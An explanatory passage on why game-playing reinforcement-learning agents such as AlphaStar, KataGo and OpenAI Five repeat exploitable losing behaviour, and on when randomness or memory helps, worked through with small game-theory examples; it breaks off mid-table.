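Most of these cases became known because somebody won. Players who beat a famous agent with a silly trick tend to talk about it, but those who try the same thing and lose usually don't. Dharna and colleagues note that accounts of surprising AI behaviour are seldom formally documented and mostly circulate as anecdotes. Their collection of 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented, is useful for learning what can happen, but it can't show how often agents behave as expected because it includes only surprises.

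These cases show that strong agents can have this kind of weakness, but not how common it is, because even the reports with precise win rates begin after someone has found a trick that works. The 97.3 per cent against KataGo is the success rate of one finished attack and does not measure how likely a new attack on a different agent is to succeed.

A few reports mention tricks that did not work. OpenAI describes a player who tried and failed to distract the Dota 2 bot by rushing it with a courier, a unit that normally carries items. Wang and colleagues tested several simple hand-written attacks. None was very effective against the version of KataGo that could not pass early, though one won almost half its games as white against the original version.

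A much better count exists for OpenAI Five, the later system for five-against-five Dota 2. Before opening it to the public in April 2019, OpenAI said it had known the one-against-one bot would be exploitable, but did not know how exploitable the new system was. Over the following days, the system won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, or about 0.6 per cent, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn't beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot*.

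WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the bots' learning, so every team faced the same version and could reuse any trick that had worked before. The first human win took about 459 games, and only three teams had won after 1,000. If anyone had found a reliable trick that was easy to copy, human wins should have risen quickly, but they stayed low.

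Four days of failed attempts do not rule out such a trick. People had used KataGo for about three years before the attack, often to practise or to analyse games, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness. Most of those people were trying to play good Go, and the attack depends on moves that would lose to an amateur.

To estimate fairly how common these weaknesses are, researchers would need to choose the agents in advance, give an exploiter the same amount of training against each, and report every result. Ding's Street Fighter test comes closest to this, and all the targets lost. But it covers only one game, and the targets often lost to the built-in opponent too.

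## Why does a trained agent keep giving the same losing answer?

A trained agent often repeats a losing answer because the policy that produced it stays the same for the whole game, whereas a person who keeps losing to the same trick will usually try something else. The bad answer comes from training, which can make an agent very strong against the opponents it practises with but leave it without a good reply to a tactic they never use.

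### When a loop has to continue forever

In one simple kind of game, repetition is unavoidable. Suppose the game has a finite number of states, where a state is a complete description of the situation, and nothing depends on chance. The agent and its opponent both use deterministic policies, and neither remembers earlier states. Then:

1. The current state determines the agent's action and the opponent's action.
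2. The state and the two actions determine the next state, so each state always leads to the same next one.
3. If a state comes up twice, everything that followed it the first time follows it again, including its own return.
4. A game with N states runs out of new ones after at most N − 1 steps. If it hasn't ended by then, it repeats forever.

A small model of AlphaStar's retreat-and-return cycle shows how this works. An army marches along a line from its own base at position 0 toward the enemy base at position 3, and wins if it arrives. At each step, the army moves one position forward if its own base is clear, or one position back if raiders are there. The raiders then fly in if the army has reached position 2, fly away if it has returned home, and otherwise stay where they are.

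| Step | Army's position | Raiders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | away |
| 1 | 1 | away |
| 2 | 2 | in the base |
| 3 | 1 | in the base |
| 4 | 0 | away |

The game is in the same state at step 4 as at step 0, so the army will never reach position 3. The model has only eight states, since there are four positions and the raiders are either in the base or away, so any pair of fixed rules would end the game or start repeating within eight steps.

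Memory could break this loop. An army that ignored every raid after the third would reach the enemy base during the fourth. In principle, an agent with memory must also end up in a loop eventually, because its memory is part of the state and a computer's memory is finite. But there are then so many states that no real game lasts long enough to force a repeat. Randomness in the agent, the opponent or the game also removes the guarantee of a loop, because the same state can then lead to different next states.

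### Situations only have to look similar

AlphaStar repeated its retreat in its game against MaNa, even though no state in that game can have occurred twice. The clock kept running, workers used up resources, and MaNa had more immortals as the game went on.

A neural network can't see every possible situation in training, so it has to give similar answers to similar situations. This is normally a strength, but it also means that an opponent doesn't have to restore an exact state. If the agent brings its army home whenever the army is far away and enemy units are in its base, the opponent only has to create some situation of that kind. (Researchers speak of state aliasing when the situations look identical to the agent.)

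Such a loop can end without the agent changing its habits, because other parts of the game keep changing. The loop MaNa exploited ended when his army was strong enough to attack.

AlphaStar did not always choose the same action in the same situation. Its policy assigned probabilities to actions, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. But a retreat across the map consists of many small actions, and an agent can vary the exact clicks while still bringing its whole army back to base.

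### Losing a game does not change the agent

A network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training adjusts them, but developers normally freeze them before the agent plays in public, so an opponent's successful raid doesn't change them. Vinyals and colleagues, for example, tested AlphaStar on the European ladder using saved copies from three stages of training.

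Freezing the weights makes the results easier to interpret, because every opponent faces the same agent. Leaving learning switched on probably would not have helped much against MaNa. AlphaStar takes thousands of actions before it receives a win or loss signal. An agent in the January 2019 league could also get 200 years of play, or about ten million ten-minute games, so one more game would have made little difference.

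Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder tests did not directly measure how easily players could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. The matchmaking system chose AlphaStar's opponents, so a player who found a weakness could not ask for a rematch.

### Why memory did not help

AlphaStar had a memory of earlier parts of a game. Its network included a long short-term memory, or LSTM, a component that carries information forward and updates it as the game goes on. The final policy received every observation since the start of the game, so in principle it could have treated the fifth raid differently from the first.

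But an agent learns to use its memory the way it learns everything else. Training strengthens the habit of storing a piece of information only if doing so improves results. If AlphaStar's training opponents rarely sent the same raiding party back again and again, keeping track of the raids would have won it few extra games.

In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) show how training can encourage an agent to use its memory. They collected opponents with clearly different strategies, some cooperative and some competitive. They then trained an agent with a recurrent network, the family that includes LSTMs, against a randomly chosen opponent in each game.

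The agent had to work out which opponent it was facing from the opponent's behaviour, and it learned to switch between cooperating and competing during a game. Cooperation can help a player in these games, unlike in StarCraft, but the same principle probably applies. AlphaStar would have needed to train against both opponents who raid once and opponents who keep coming back, and telling them apart would have had to help it win more often.

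### How training narrows an agent's play

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that led to good results. Suppose an agent can choose plan A, which wins 55 per cent of games against its current training opponents, or plan B, which wins 50 per cent. If it chooses A with probability p, its average win rate is 0.50 + 0.05p. This is highest at p = 1, so training pushes the agent towards always choosing A, even though B is nearly as good.

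The agent then practices B less and less. At p = 0.99 it tries B once in 100 games, and at p = 0.9999 once in 10,000, so it has little chance to improve at B or learn that B has become the better plan. DeepMind describes this as a vicious cycle in which valid strategies seem less and less effective because the agent has abandoned them.

StarCraft makes the problem worse because a new strategy often works only when a player carries it out well. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds flying units without knowing how to use them, it loses more games and learns not to build them. It is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of correct actions it would need to discover that flying units are useful.

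DeepMind dealt with this partly by starting its agent's training with human games and penalising the agent for straying too far from human play. In a simplified test, an agent trained without human data was rated only 149, on a scale where a program that does nothing scores zero. An agent trained with all of DeepMind's methods for using human data reached 1,540.

### The same two shots in 20 training runs

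An experiment with a hockey video game shows how narrow the results of training can be. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of EA Sports NHL 26, in order to find the goalkeeper's weaknesses. The attacker had the same kinds of controls as a human player.

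Of 20 training runs with different random starting points, nine settled on a snapshot from the left side of the goal and eleven on a backhand shot from the right. The learning algorithm encourages varied actions during training, but it still arrived at the same two solutions.

The researchers then tried RAID, which trains a series of attackers one after another. A new attacker gets no reward for scoring with a shot that an earlier one has already found. Two shots count as the same if they are of the same type and taken within two metres of each other. In two experiments, RAID found both of the original shots and eight more. Six strategies from its first use matched weaknesses that human testers had already discovered.

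The method produced many ways to beat the goalkeeper, but not an unlimited number. In an experiment with 30 attackers, 11 failed to reach the minimum scoring rate of 10 per cent, most of them in the second half of the experiment.

The attacker's narrowness was not necessarily a fault because, as Fuchs and colleagues point out, an algorithm that looks for the highest reward should keep finding the same solutions if those are clearly the best. The goalkeeper was also a fixed program, so it could not learn to counter the attacker's usual shot. The experiment shows that ordinary training can leave good alternatives undiscovered, but it does not show that this makes the attacker exploitable.

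Training can also settle on a worse option because it is easier to reach. Tang and colleagues demonstrate this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag and a hare. In one version, each gets 4 points if they hunt the stag together and 1 point if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter loses 100 points and the other gets 3.

Hunting the stag is better only if the other hunter will do the same with a probability above 101/102, or about 99 per cent. Two agents that start with random strategies rarely hunt the stag that often, so each learns to hunt hares. Tang and colleagues' theorem implies that, with these numbers, standard training has at most about a 2 per cent chance of finding the stag outcome, which is four times as good for both players.

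### What self-play leaves out

In self-play, an agent meets only the tactics its training opponents use, so it practises a smaller range of situations as their play becomes narrower.

An agent can also forget an answer it once had. A neural network stores all its answers in the same weights, so training on other situations can change an answer the agent no longer practises. OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term "strategy collapse" for one form of this. A handful of strategies is enough to beat the agent's latest version, so the agent gradually loses its ability to handle other kinds of opponent.

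To reduce this problem, OpenAI Five played 80 per cent of its training games against its latest version and 20 per cent against past versions. Each past version had a score that fell whenever the current agent beat it, so older versions ended up with very low scores when the agent was improving quickly. This saved time on opponents that were no longer challenging. But even from the older versions, the agent could learn only the tactics that those versions used.

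A test by Vinyals and colleagues shows that an agent can earn a strong rating despite forgetting how to beat some of its earlier versions. They compared ordinary self-play with three methods that also used past opponents, and tracked each agent's lowest win rate against any of its earlier versions. Averaged over training, this rate was 46 per cent for ordinary self-play and about 70 per cent for the other methods. Yet ordinary self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the best method's 1,540.

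### How strategy cycling works

Forgetting matters most when old strategies can become useful again. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* explains when this happens by distinguishing two kinds of game. In a transitive game, each agent has a single level of skill, and the difference in skill determines the result, so an agent that beats the latest agent also beats all the weaker ones. In a cyclic game, each agent's losses to some opponents exactly balance its wins against others, so no agent is better than the rest on average.

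The paper illustrates the second kind with the disc game. Each agent is a point on a disc, with coordinates (x, y). When it plays an opponent at (u, v), its score is xv − yu, and a positive score is a win. Suppose the disc has a radius of 1 and self-play always trains a best response to the latest agent. Starting from (1, 0), it produces this sequence:

| Agent | Position | Score against previous agent | Score against first agent |
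|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | – | 0 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Every new agent beats the previous one by the largest possible margin, but the fourth loses to the first, and the fifth is identical to the first. Anyone who compared each agent only with its predecessor would see steady progress. The agent at the centre, (0, 0), scores zero against everyone, so its exploitability is zero, but this form of self-play never reaches it.

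Most games combine a transitive part and a cyclic part. The paper proves that any two-player zero-sum game between agents can be split this way if it treats both players alike. Agents can therefore become more skilful overall while still cycling through the same tactics.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that the balance between the two parts depends on skill. They compare a game to a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of cycles. Very weak players lose to almost everyone and the strongest players have few weaknesses, so there are few cycles at either end. In the middle, players have different styles that beat some opponents and lose to others, so there are more cycles.

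The researchers found this shape in nine games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found it in data from two online chess sites by counting groups of three strategies in which each beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that complex games contain extremely long cycles. In the proof, players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, and then one loses on purpose according to an agreed table. The more information they can exchange before the result is settled, the longer the cycle can be. Even noughts and crosses allows a cycle of 47 strategies, and Go has one of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

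Those strategies are weak, and people would hardly ever use them, so the proof does not show that training will run into such a cycle. But Czarnecki and colleagues think cycles may affect learning algorithms more than humans, because an algorithm may settle on a very weak strategy if that strategy happens to beat its training opponents.

Strategy cycling is probably not the best explanation for AlphaStar's loss to MaNa. DeepMind reported that the newest agents made up most of the equilibrium mixture of its January league. Vinyals and colleagues found the same pattern in the later league and took it as a sign that training was not cycling or regressing. If it had been cycling, some old agents should have become useful again.

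But this evidence covers only strategies that some agent in the league used, so it would miss a tactic that none of them had tried, such as a raid that keeps returning. The Dota 2 bot's loss to Pajkatt's early healing item was a similar case, since the bot could not have forgotten how to counter a tactic it had never faced.

### Counting blind spots in Nim

Nobody knows the best move in every StarCraft situation, so researchers find an agent's blind spots only by chance. Nim is simple enough that they can check an agent's moves against the best ones. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

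A short calculation gives the perfect move. Write the size of each heap in binary, as a sum of ones, twos, fours and eights, and add up the columns. The player who is about to move can force a win unless every total is even. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the calculation is:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
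| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Taking the whole heap of 9 leaves totals of 0, 2, 2 and 4. They are all even, so the opponent is in a losing position.

In *Impartial Games* (2022), Zhou and Riis trained agents to play Nim using AlphaZero's method, which combines a neural network with search, as KataGo does. The journal *Machine Learning* published the study in 2026, according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026).

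The agents improved against their own earlier versions, but their grasp of the game got much worse as the number of heaps increased:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Correct judgements of who is winning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, no better than guessing |

Even the five-heap agent misjudged some positions badly. In the starting position, it gave a probability of 97.9 per cent to the winning move, taking all 9 counters from the largest heap. But if the heap of 7 had only 5 counters, it gave 97.4 per cent to taking 8 from the largest heap, which loses. The winning move is to take 7.

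More search did not help. Of more than 4 million simulated continuations, the program spent only about nine (0.00021 per cent) on the winning move. The network correctly evaluated taking 8 as bad, but it gave the winning move such a low probability that the search almost never tried it. In a six-heap position where the network was less confident in its wrong answer, the search did find the winning move.

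Such blind spots also occur in chess. Zhou and Riis describe a game in which Leela Chess Zero, a strong program that also learned by self-play, missed a forced checkmate in five moves. It could not find the checkmate even after searching more than a million positions.

The five-heap blind spot seems to fit the idea that self-play doesn't cover enough situations. The position is one move from the start, but it arises only if the first player takes 2 from the heap of 7 instead of making the winning move. A well-trained agent would rarely do that, although Zhou and Riis did add randomness to the choice of moves in training.

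Two further experiments point to a different main cause. Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored a separate answer for each position, and kept the rest of the training the same. The table chose the right move in about 80 per cent of positions, roughly twice as often as the network. The agent had therefore visited enough positions to learn many more correct moves than the network could.

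In a modified version of the game, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy was then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

The main difficulty was therefore the odd-or-even rule. Neural networks struggle with such rules because a single counter can change the answer. Seeing most of the heaps doesn't help you tell who is winning, whereas seeing most of a chess or Go board usually gives you a rough idea. Nim shows that an agent can improve steadily in self-play and still have blind spots, but it is weaker evidence that narrow practice caused them.

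### Is narrowness itself the problem?

A narrow policy can be perfectly safe, like that of the unbeatable noughts-and-crosses program with its fixed table. If a Nim agent moves first and takes the whole heap of 9, only 384 of the 3,840 positions can occur afterwards. The agent can be unbeatable as first player even if it would play badly in the 90 per cent of positions that its opening move rules out.

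Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every legal position. An agent only has to be a champion to have an exploitability of zero.

The five-heap blind spot may not make the agent any more exploitable. The agent faces that position only when it plays second and the opponent's first move is a mistake. It then misses a chance to win, but a perfect opponent would have avoided the mistake and won.

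KataGo's weakness was more serious because the cyclic attack led it into situations where its wrong answers lost it the game. To be safe, an agent needs good enough answers in every situation an opponent can create, including those that only bad or strange moves would produce.

In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, no deterministic policy can counter every opposing strategy, so an agent that relies on too few strategies is vulnerable. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), non-transitive games often have an equilibrium in which the players choose between several strategies at random.

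AlphaStar probably did not need to be unpredictable to escape MaNa's trap, even though StarCraft also has elements of rock-paper-scissors. Bringing the army home may have been a reasonable response to the first raid, but the agent lacked a good response to repeated raids. Leaving a few suitable units at home every time would have been just as predictable, but MaNa would have gained much less from each raid.

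## When should randomness help in theory?

AlphaStar kept pulling its whole army back to its base, so MaNa could plan around the retreats. An obvious remedy is to make the agent sometimes respond differently.

In theory, randomness can help if an opponent anticipates the agent's choice, or if the agent can't tell apart situations that call for different choices. In both cases the agent has to choose each option with the right probability, and a better option or a better memory often helps more than randomising.

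### A raid game

Here is an invented game, loosely modelled on MaNa's raids. The agent's army is on its way to attack when enemy units appear at the agent's base. The agent must send the army home or let it continue, without knowing whether the units are a small raid or a full invasion. The table gives the agent's payoffs, and the opponent gains whatever the agent loses.

| Agent's response | Against a raid | Against an invasion |
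|---|---|---|
| Return home | −1 | +1 |
| Continue the attack | +2 | −4 |

An agent that always returns guarantees itself only −1 per attack, because an opponent who knows its habit can raid every time. Always continuing is worse, because the opponent can invade every time and the agent gets −4.

If the agent returns with probability p, its average payoff is 2 − 3p against a raid and 5p − 4 against an invasion. Raising p lowers the first payoff and raises the second, so the agent's worst-case average is highest where the two are equal, at p = 0.75, where both are −0.25. Even an opponent that knows p cannot push the agent's average below −0.25.

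This mixture would also tend to break a retreat-and-return cycle. Against an opponent who only raids, the agent returns three times on average before it continues its attack, and returns ten times in a row only about 6 per cent of the time.

As in matching pennies, an agent that plays for the guarantee gives up the chance to exploit a predictable opponent. It averages −0.25 even against an opponent who always raids, although continuing every time would earn it +2.

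### Why adding noise is not enough

Randomising in the wrong proportions can be worse than not randomising at all. An agent that flips a fair coin guarantees only −1.5, because its base is undefended in half of all invasions.

Action noise, which is randomness added without regard to which choices are worth varying, has the same problem. Take an agent that would normally always return, and replace its choice with a coin flip a fraction e of the time:

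| Fraction replaced (e) | Payoff against raids | Payoff against invasions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −0.85 | +0.75 | −0.85 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | +0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

A little noise helps slightly. Setting e = 0.5 gives the best possible mixture, in which the agent returns 75 per cent of the time, but a designer would have to know the payoffs to choose that value. Above e = 0.8, the agent does worse than with no noise.

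Noise also does more harm when some actions are bad. If the agent had a third option that lost it 10 points against either attack, noise at e = 0.5 would make the agent choose it one time in six. The guarantee would fall to −2, twice as bad as always returning.

Even an agent that needs to randomise has to avoid bad moves. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to play Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. The researchers wanted the agent to approach a Nash equilibrium, which in such games generally requires a mixed strategy. But the formula that turned the network's outputs into probabilities gave every action some chance of being played, so the agent occasionally made clear mistakes. The researchers therefore removed actions with very low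 probabilities.

### A better option can beat the best mixture

In a variant of the raid game, the agent can also leave a detachment at home and attack with the rest of its army. This choice earns +1 against a raid and 0 against an invasion.

An agent that leaves a detachment every time is completely predictable, but it guarantees itself a payoff of 0. The best random mixture of returning and continuing guarantees only −0.25.

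Mixing still helps. If the agent leaves a detachment two thirds of the time, returns with everything one third of the time, and never continues with the whole army, it averages 1/3 against either attack. That is 4/3 points better than always returning, which scores −1. The option to leave a detachment accounts for 1 point of the improvement on its own, and randomness adds the other 1/3.

These figures depend on the invented payoffs, and a weaker detachment might not be worth using. But an extra option cannot lower the best payoff the agent can guarantee, because the agent can ignore it.

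When the agent has identified the attack, leaving a detachment is never the best response, because continuing is better against a raid and returning is better against an invasion. Leaving a detachment is best only when the agent thinks the chance of a raid is between one third and four fifths.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) prove more generally, in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, that the best policy for an uncertain agent may take actions that would be wrong in every environment it considers possible. An agent that learned the best reply to each kind of attack separately could therefore miss the detachment.

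### When players can see each other's choices

Randomness helps in the raid game because both sides choose without seeing what the other has chosen. The agent's best guarantee changes if one side can look first:

| What the players can see | Return or continue only | With the detachment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the type of attack before responding | +1 | +1 |
| Neither sees the other's choice | −0.25 | +1/3 |
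| The opponent sees the response before choosing the attack | −1 | 0 |

An agent that can identify the attack continues against raids and returns against invasions. Its worst outcome is +1, against an invasion. Good scouting is therefore worth more in this game than any random mix of the two actions.

Randomising does harm if the opponent sees the army's move before choosing its own. The opponent then raids when the army turns for home and invades when it doesn't, so the agent's 75:25 mixture averages −1.75, compared with −1 for always returning. This partly applies to the AlphaStar case. MaNa had an observer following the army, so he could see some of AlphaStar's response before deciding what to do next, although he could not undo what he had already committed.

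In both of these versions the players act in turn and see everything, and the agent needs no randomness. *Randomness for Free*, by Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010), shows that the same holds for all two-player zero-sum games of this kind. For a finite game, the reason is easiest to see by working backwards from the end:

1. At the last move, the player knows the result of each option. A random mixture gives an average of those results, which can't be better than the best one.
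2. The player can therefore choose the best option outright, which gives that position a definite value.
3. The same argument applies to the move before, and so on back to the start.

Go is a game of this kind, so KataGo needed to evaluate the ring of stones correctly to withstand the cyclic attack, but it did not need to play unpredictably.

A flawed agent may still gain from varying its moves in such games. An agent might rate two moves as equally good when one of them loses. If it always picks the losing move, an opponent who has studied it wins every time, whereas an agent that chooses between the two at random makes the mistake only half the time.

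Randomness can help even a perfect player when the players move simultaneously or hide information from each other, as they do in StarCraft. Chatterjee and colleagues find that randomised strategies can achieve more than deterministic ones in each class of two-player games with either feature, though not necessarily in every game.

One of their examples is a trap that only randomness can break. A player is trying to reach a goal, and the opponent puts her in one of two positions that she can't tell apart. Each position needs a different move, and if she guesses wrong, she has to try again.

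Any deterministic plan fails here, however good the player's memory, because an opponent who knows the plan can choose a position that defeats it every time. The player then stays in a behavioural loop forever. If she flips a coin instead, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does, so the chance that she is still stuck after ten attempts is less than 0.1 per cent.

### When different situations look the same

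State aliasing can be a reason to randomise even without an opponent. A standard textbook example is a three-square corridor with an exit at the right-hand end.

The agent starts on the left-hand square and can choose left or right at each step. Choosing left on the left-hand square does nothing. On the middle square the controls are reversed, so choosing right moves the agent left. The agent can't tell the squares apart and has no memory, so it must choose right with the same probability p on every square.

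Both deterministic policies fail. An agent that always chooses right moves back and forth between the first two squares, and one that always chooses left never leaves the first.

For other values of p, let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be the average number of steps needed to leave from each square. Each step leads to one of two squares, which gives three equations:

- T₁ = 1 + pT₂ + (1 − p)T₁
- T₂ = 1 + pT₁ + (1 − p)T₃
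- T₃ = 1 + (1 − p)T₂

Solving them gives T₁ = 2(2 − p) / (p(1 − p)).

| Chance of choosing right (p) | Average steps to the exit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82.1 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.59 | 11.66 |
| 0.95 | 44.2 |
| 1 | never leaves |

The best probability is about 0.59, although a fair coin is nearly as good. The rows for 0.05 and 0.95 show the results for an otherwise deterministic agent that replaces 10 per cent of its choices with coin flips. That noise eventually frees the agent, but escape takes about four times as long as with the best mixture if the agent's usual choice is right, and about seven times as long if it is left.

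Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), show that the loss from aliasing can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the agent moves between two states that look the same. Action A is right in one state and action B is right in the other. The right action earns a reward and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one brings an equal penalty and leaves the agent where it is.

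With a reward of 1 point and a penalty of 1 point, the totals over 100 steps are:

| Policy | Total over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Always the same action | −98 at best |
| Coin flip at every step | 0 on average |
| Alternate A and B | 98 at worst |
| Choose with the state visible | 100 |

The agent that always takes the same action may be right once, but then it loses on every later turn. An agent without memory can do no better than flip a coin. This avoids the unbroken run of losses but still scores far below an agent that alternates, which only needs to remember its last action. Multiplying the rewards and penalties can make all these gaps arbitrarily large.

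### Memory can replace randomness

If aliasing is the only problem, an agent with enough memory never needs randomness. In the corridor, it can count its steps and get out in three by choosing right, left, right.

Randomising amounts to choosing between deterministic plans, so the average result can't be better than that of the best plan. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done can follow that plan, but an agent without memory may not be able to, because the plan may require different actions in situations that look the same.

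The argument holds only if the environment doesn't react to the agent's choice of plan. In the raid game, the opponent's best attack depends on what the agent intends to do, so the agent needs to randomize even if it has perfect memory.

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study agents that forget. They call an agent absentminded if it can't tell whether it has already been in the situation it now faces. For example, a driver might have to go left at the first junction and right at the second, but be unable to remember whether she has passed the first. She fails if she always turns the same way, but if she goes left with probability p at each junction and right otherwise, she succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

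A model of a forgetful agent can also describe many copies of one agent that don't communicate. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that runs separately on many phones for a day. A deterministic policy would show everyone the same content, which would reveal very little about what people like. Randomising lets the copies show different content without coordinating.

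The right mixture can be hard to compute. If a single player has perfect recall, a computer can find the best strategy efficiently. Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard for forgetful players, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. It is NP-hard even in very shallow games where every decision looks the same to the player.

### Unfamiliar situations

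Ghosh and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar situation acts like hidden information even when the agent can see everything, because the agent has not learned what its observations mean.

In their example, an agent must name the item of clothing in a picture. It keeps guessing until it is right and loses a point for every wrong guess. Standard training produces an agent that either gets the answer at once or repeats the same wrong guess indefinitely.

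Suppose the agent's training justifies 90 per cent confidence that a new picture shows a coat and 10 per cent that it shows a shirt. Several policies are possible:

| Policy | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|
| Always coat | never finishes in 10% of games |
| Coin flip each time | 2 |
| Coat 90%, shirt 10% | 2 |
| Coat 75%, shirt 25% | 1.6 |
| Coat first, then shirt | 1.1 |

Ghosh and colleagues show that an agent without memory should guess each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. Here the square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1, which gives the 75:25 mixture. An agent that remembers its guesses does better by ruling out wrong answers.

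They also prove that general methods of adding randomness, which ignore what the agent is unsure about, can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy. For example, an agent should follow the route it knows in a maze like those it trained on, but may do better to explore at random in an unfamiliar one. Adding the same amount of noise in both mazes would disrupt the known route and might still be too little for the unfamiliar maze.

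For AlphaStar, too, randomness would have been a cruder substitute for using its memory to work through other responses to the raids.

### Randomising each action, each plan or each game

A StarCraft agent takes thousands of actions in a game, so a policy of returning home 75 per cent of the time could mean several things.

If the agent randomises each action separately, its army may achieve nothing. Say the army is 20 steps from home, and each step has a 75 per cent chance of going towards home and a 25 per cent chance of going away. After 20 steps, it will on average be only halfway home, where it is neither defending nor attacking. To carry out the mixture from the raid game, the agent has to draw a plan at random at the start of each attack and stick to it until the attack ends.

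A different problem with drawing only once per game is that the opponent can tell from the first response which kind of agent it faces. Suppose one agent is picked at random, before a game with ten attacks, from a pool in which 75 per cent always return and 25 per cent always continue. The opponent makes the first attack without knowing which kind it faces, but in the other nine it raids an agent that returns and invades one that continues.

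| What the agent draws | Guaranteed average total over ten attacks |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and always returns | −10 |
| One fixed response for the whole game | −16 |
| A new response for each attack | −2.5 |

Drawing once per game is the worst of the three, even though the proportions are right. It protects the agent during the first attack but leaves the agent completely predictable for the other nine. DeepMind's approach in December 2018, which drew a new agent for each game, had the same limitation.

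These methods can be equivalent. Kuhn's theorem, a classic result in game theory, shows that a player that never forgets what it has seen and done can achieve exactly the same by drawing a complete strategy before the game as by drawing each action during it. For the methods to be equivalent in the raid game, the pool would have to include all 1,024 sequences of responses to the ten attacks, not only the two that repeat the same response throughout.

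An agent that samples its actions one at a time can still follow a coherent plan if it remembers its earlier actions. For example, it could choose its first step at random and then keep going in the same direction.

The theorem relies on unlimited memory, which no computer has. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, show that for players with finite memory in games that go on forever, randomly choosing a strategy once per game is strictly weaker than randomly choosing each action. A player who flips a coin every round can produce infinitely many different sequences of actions. A finite set of deterministic programs can't, because each program eventually repeats itself when the game around it does, and the initial random choice then only determines which loop the player ends up in.

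Main and Randour also consider agents that change their memory at random during the game. Such an agent could pick a plan at random when a raid begins and remember it until the raid ends. Random memory changes allow some behaviour that agents cannot produce by randomising only their starting memory and their actions.

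## What happened when randomness was added to agents or taken away?

In several experiments, randomness helped agents stop repeating their own mistakes, but adding the same amount in every situation often helped little or caused new mistakes. Most of these experiments had no opponent. The main exception is DeepNash, a Stratego agent that DeepMind trained to be unpredictable. DeepMind then had to remove some of the randomness.

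### Guessing again after a wrong answer

Ghosh and colleagues tried out their clothing-guessing task on a real agent. They trained it on 10,000 small pictures with ten possible labels, using a method that estimates the value of each action and always picks the highest. They then tested it on new pictures, with a limit of 20 guesses each, and compared it with two alternatives:

- an agent that made the same first guess but, if it was wrong, chose at random from all ten labels
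- an agent that tried the labels in order from most to least likely, leaving out any that had failed

All three did equally well on the training pictures. On new pictures, both alternatives beat the trained agent, which kept repeating its first answer when that answer was wrong.

Under the rules of the task, the trained agent always makes 20 wrong guesses if its first guess is wrong. An agent that guesses at random after a wrong first guess makes 8.8 wrong guesses on average, although it still fails to find the answer 14 per cent of the time. An agent that rules out each label it has tried can't make more than nine.

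The researchers added this randomness by hand, as a rule that applied only after a failure, and there was no opponent. An opponent that could change the right answer after each guess could defeat any fixed order of elimination, but a random guess would still be right one time in ten.

### Why the same noise everywhere can fail

Ghosh and colleagues use a branching maze to prove that general-purpose randomness can do arbitrarily badly. At each junction the agent goes left or right. The exit is at the end of either the all-left route or the all-right route, with equal probability, and every other route leads back to the start. The agent knows where it is in the maze but does not remember earlier attempts.

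An agent that always takes the same route never gets out if the exit is on the other side. The best policy without memory is to flip a coin at the first junction and then keep turning the same way, which takes two attempts on average. No uncertainty remains after the first junction, so any further randomness only does harm.

The table shows the average number of attempts if the agent also takes 5 per cent of its later turns in the wrong direction, or flips a coin at every junction.

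| Junctions on each route | Random at first junction only | Plus 5% wrong turns later | Coin flip at every junction |
|---|---|---|---|
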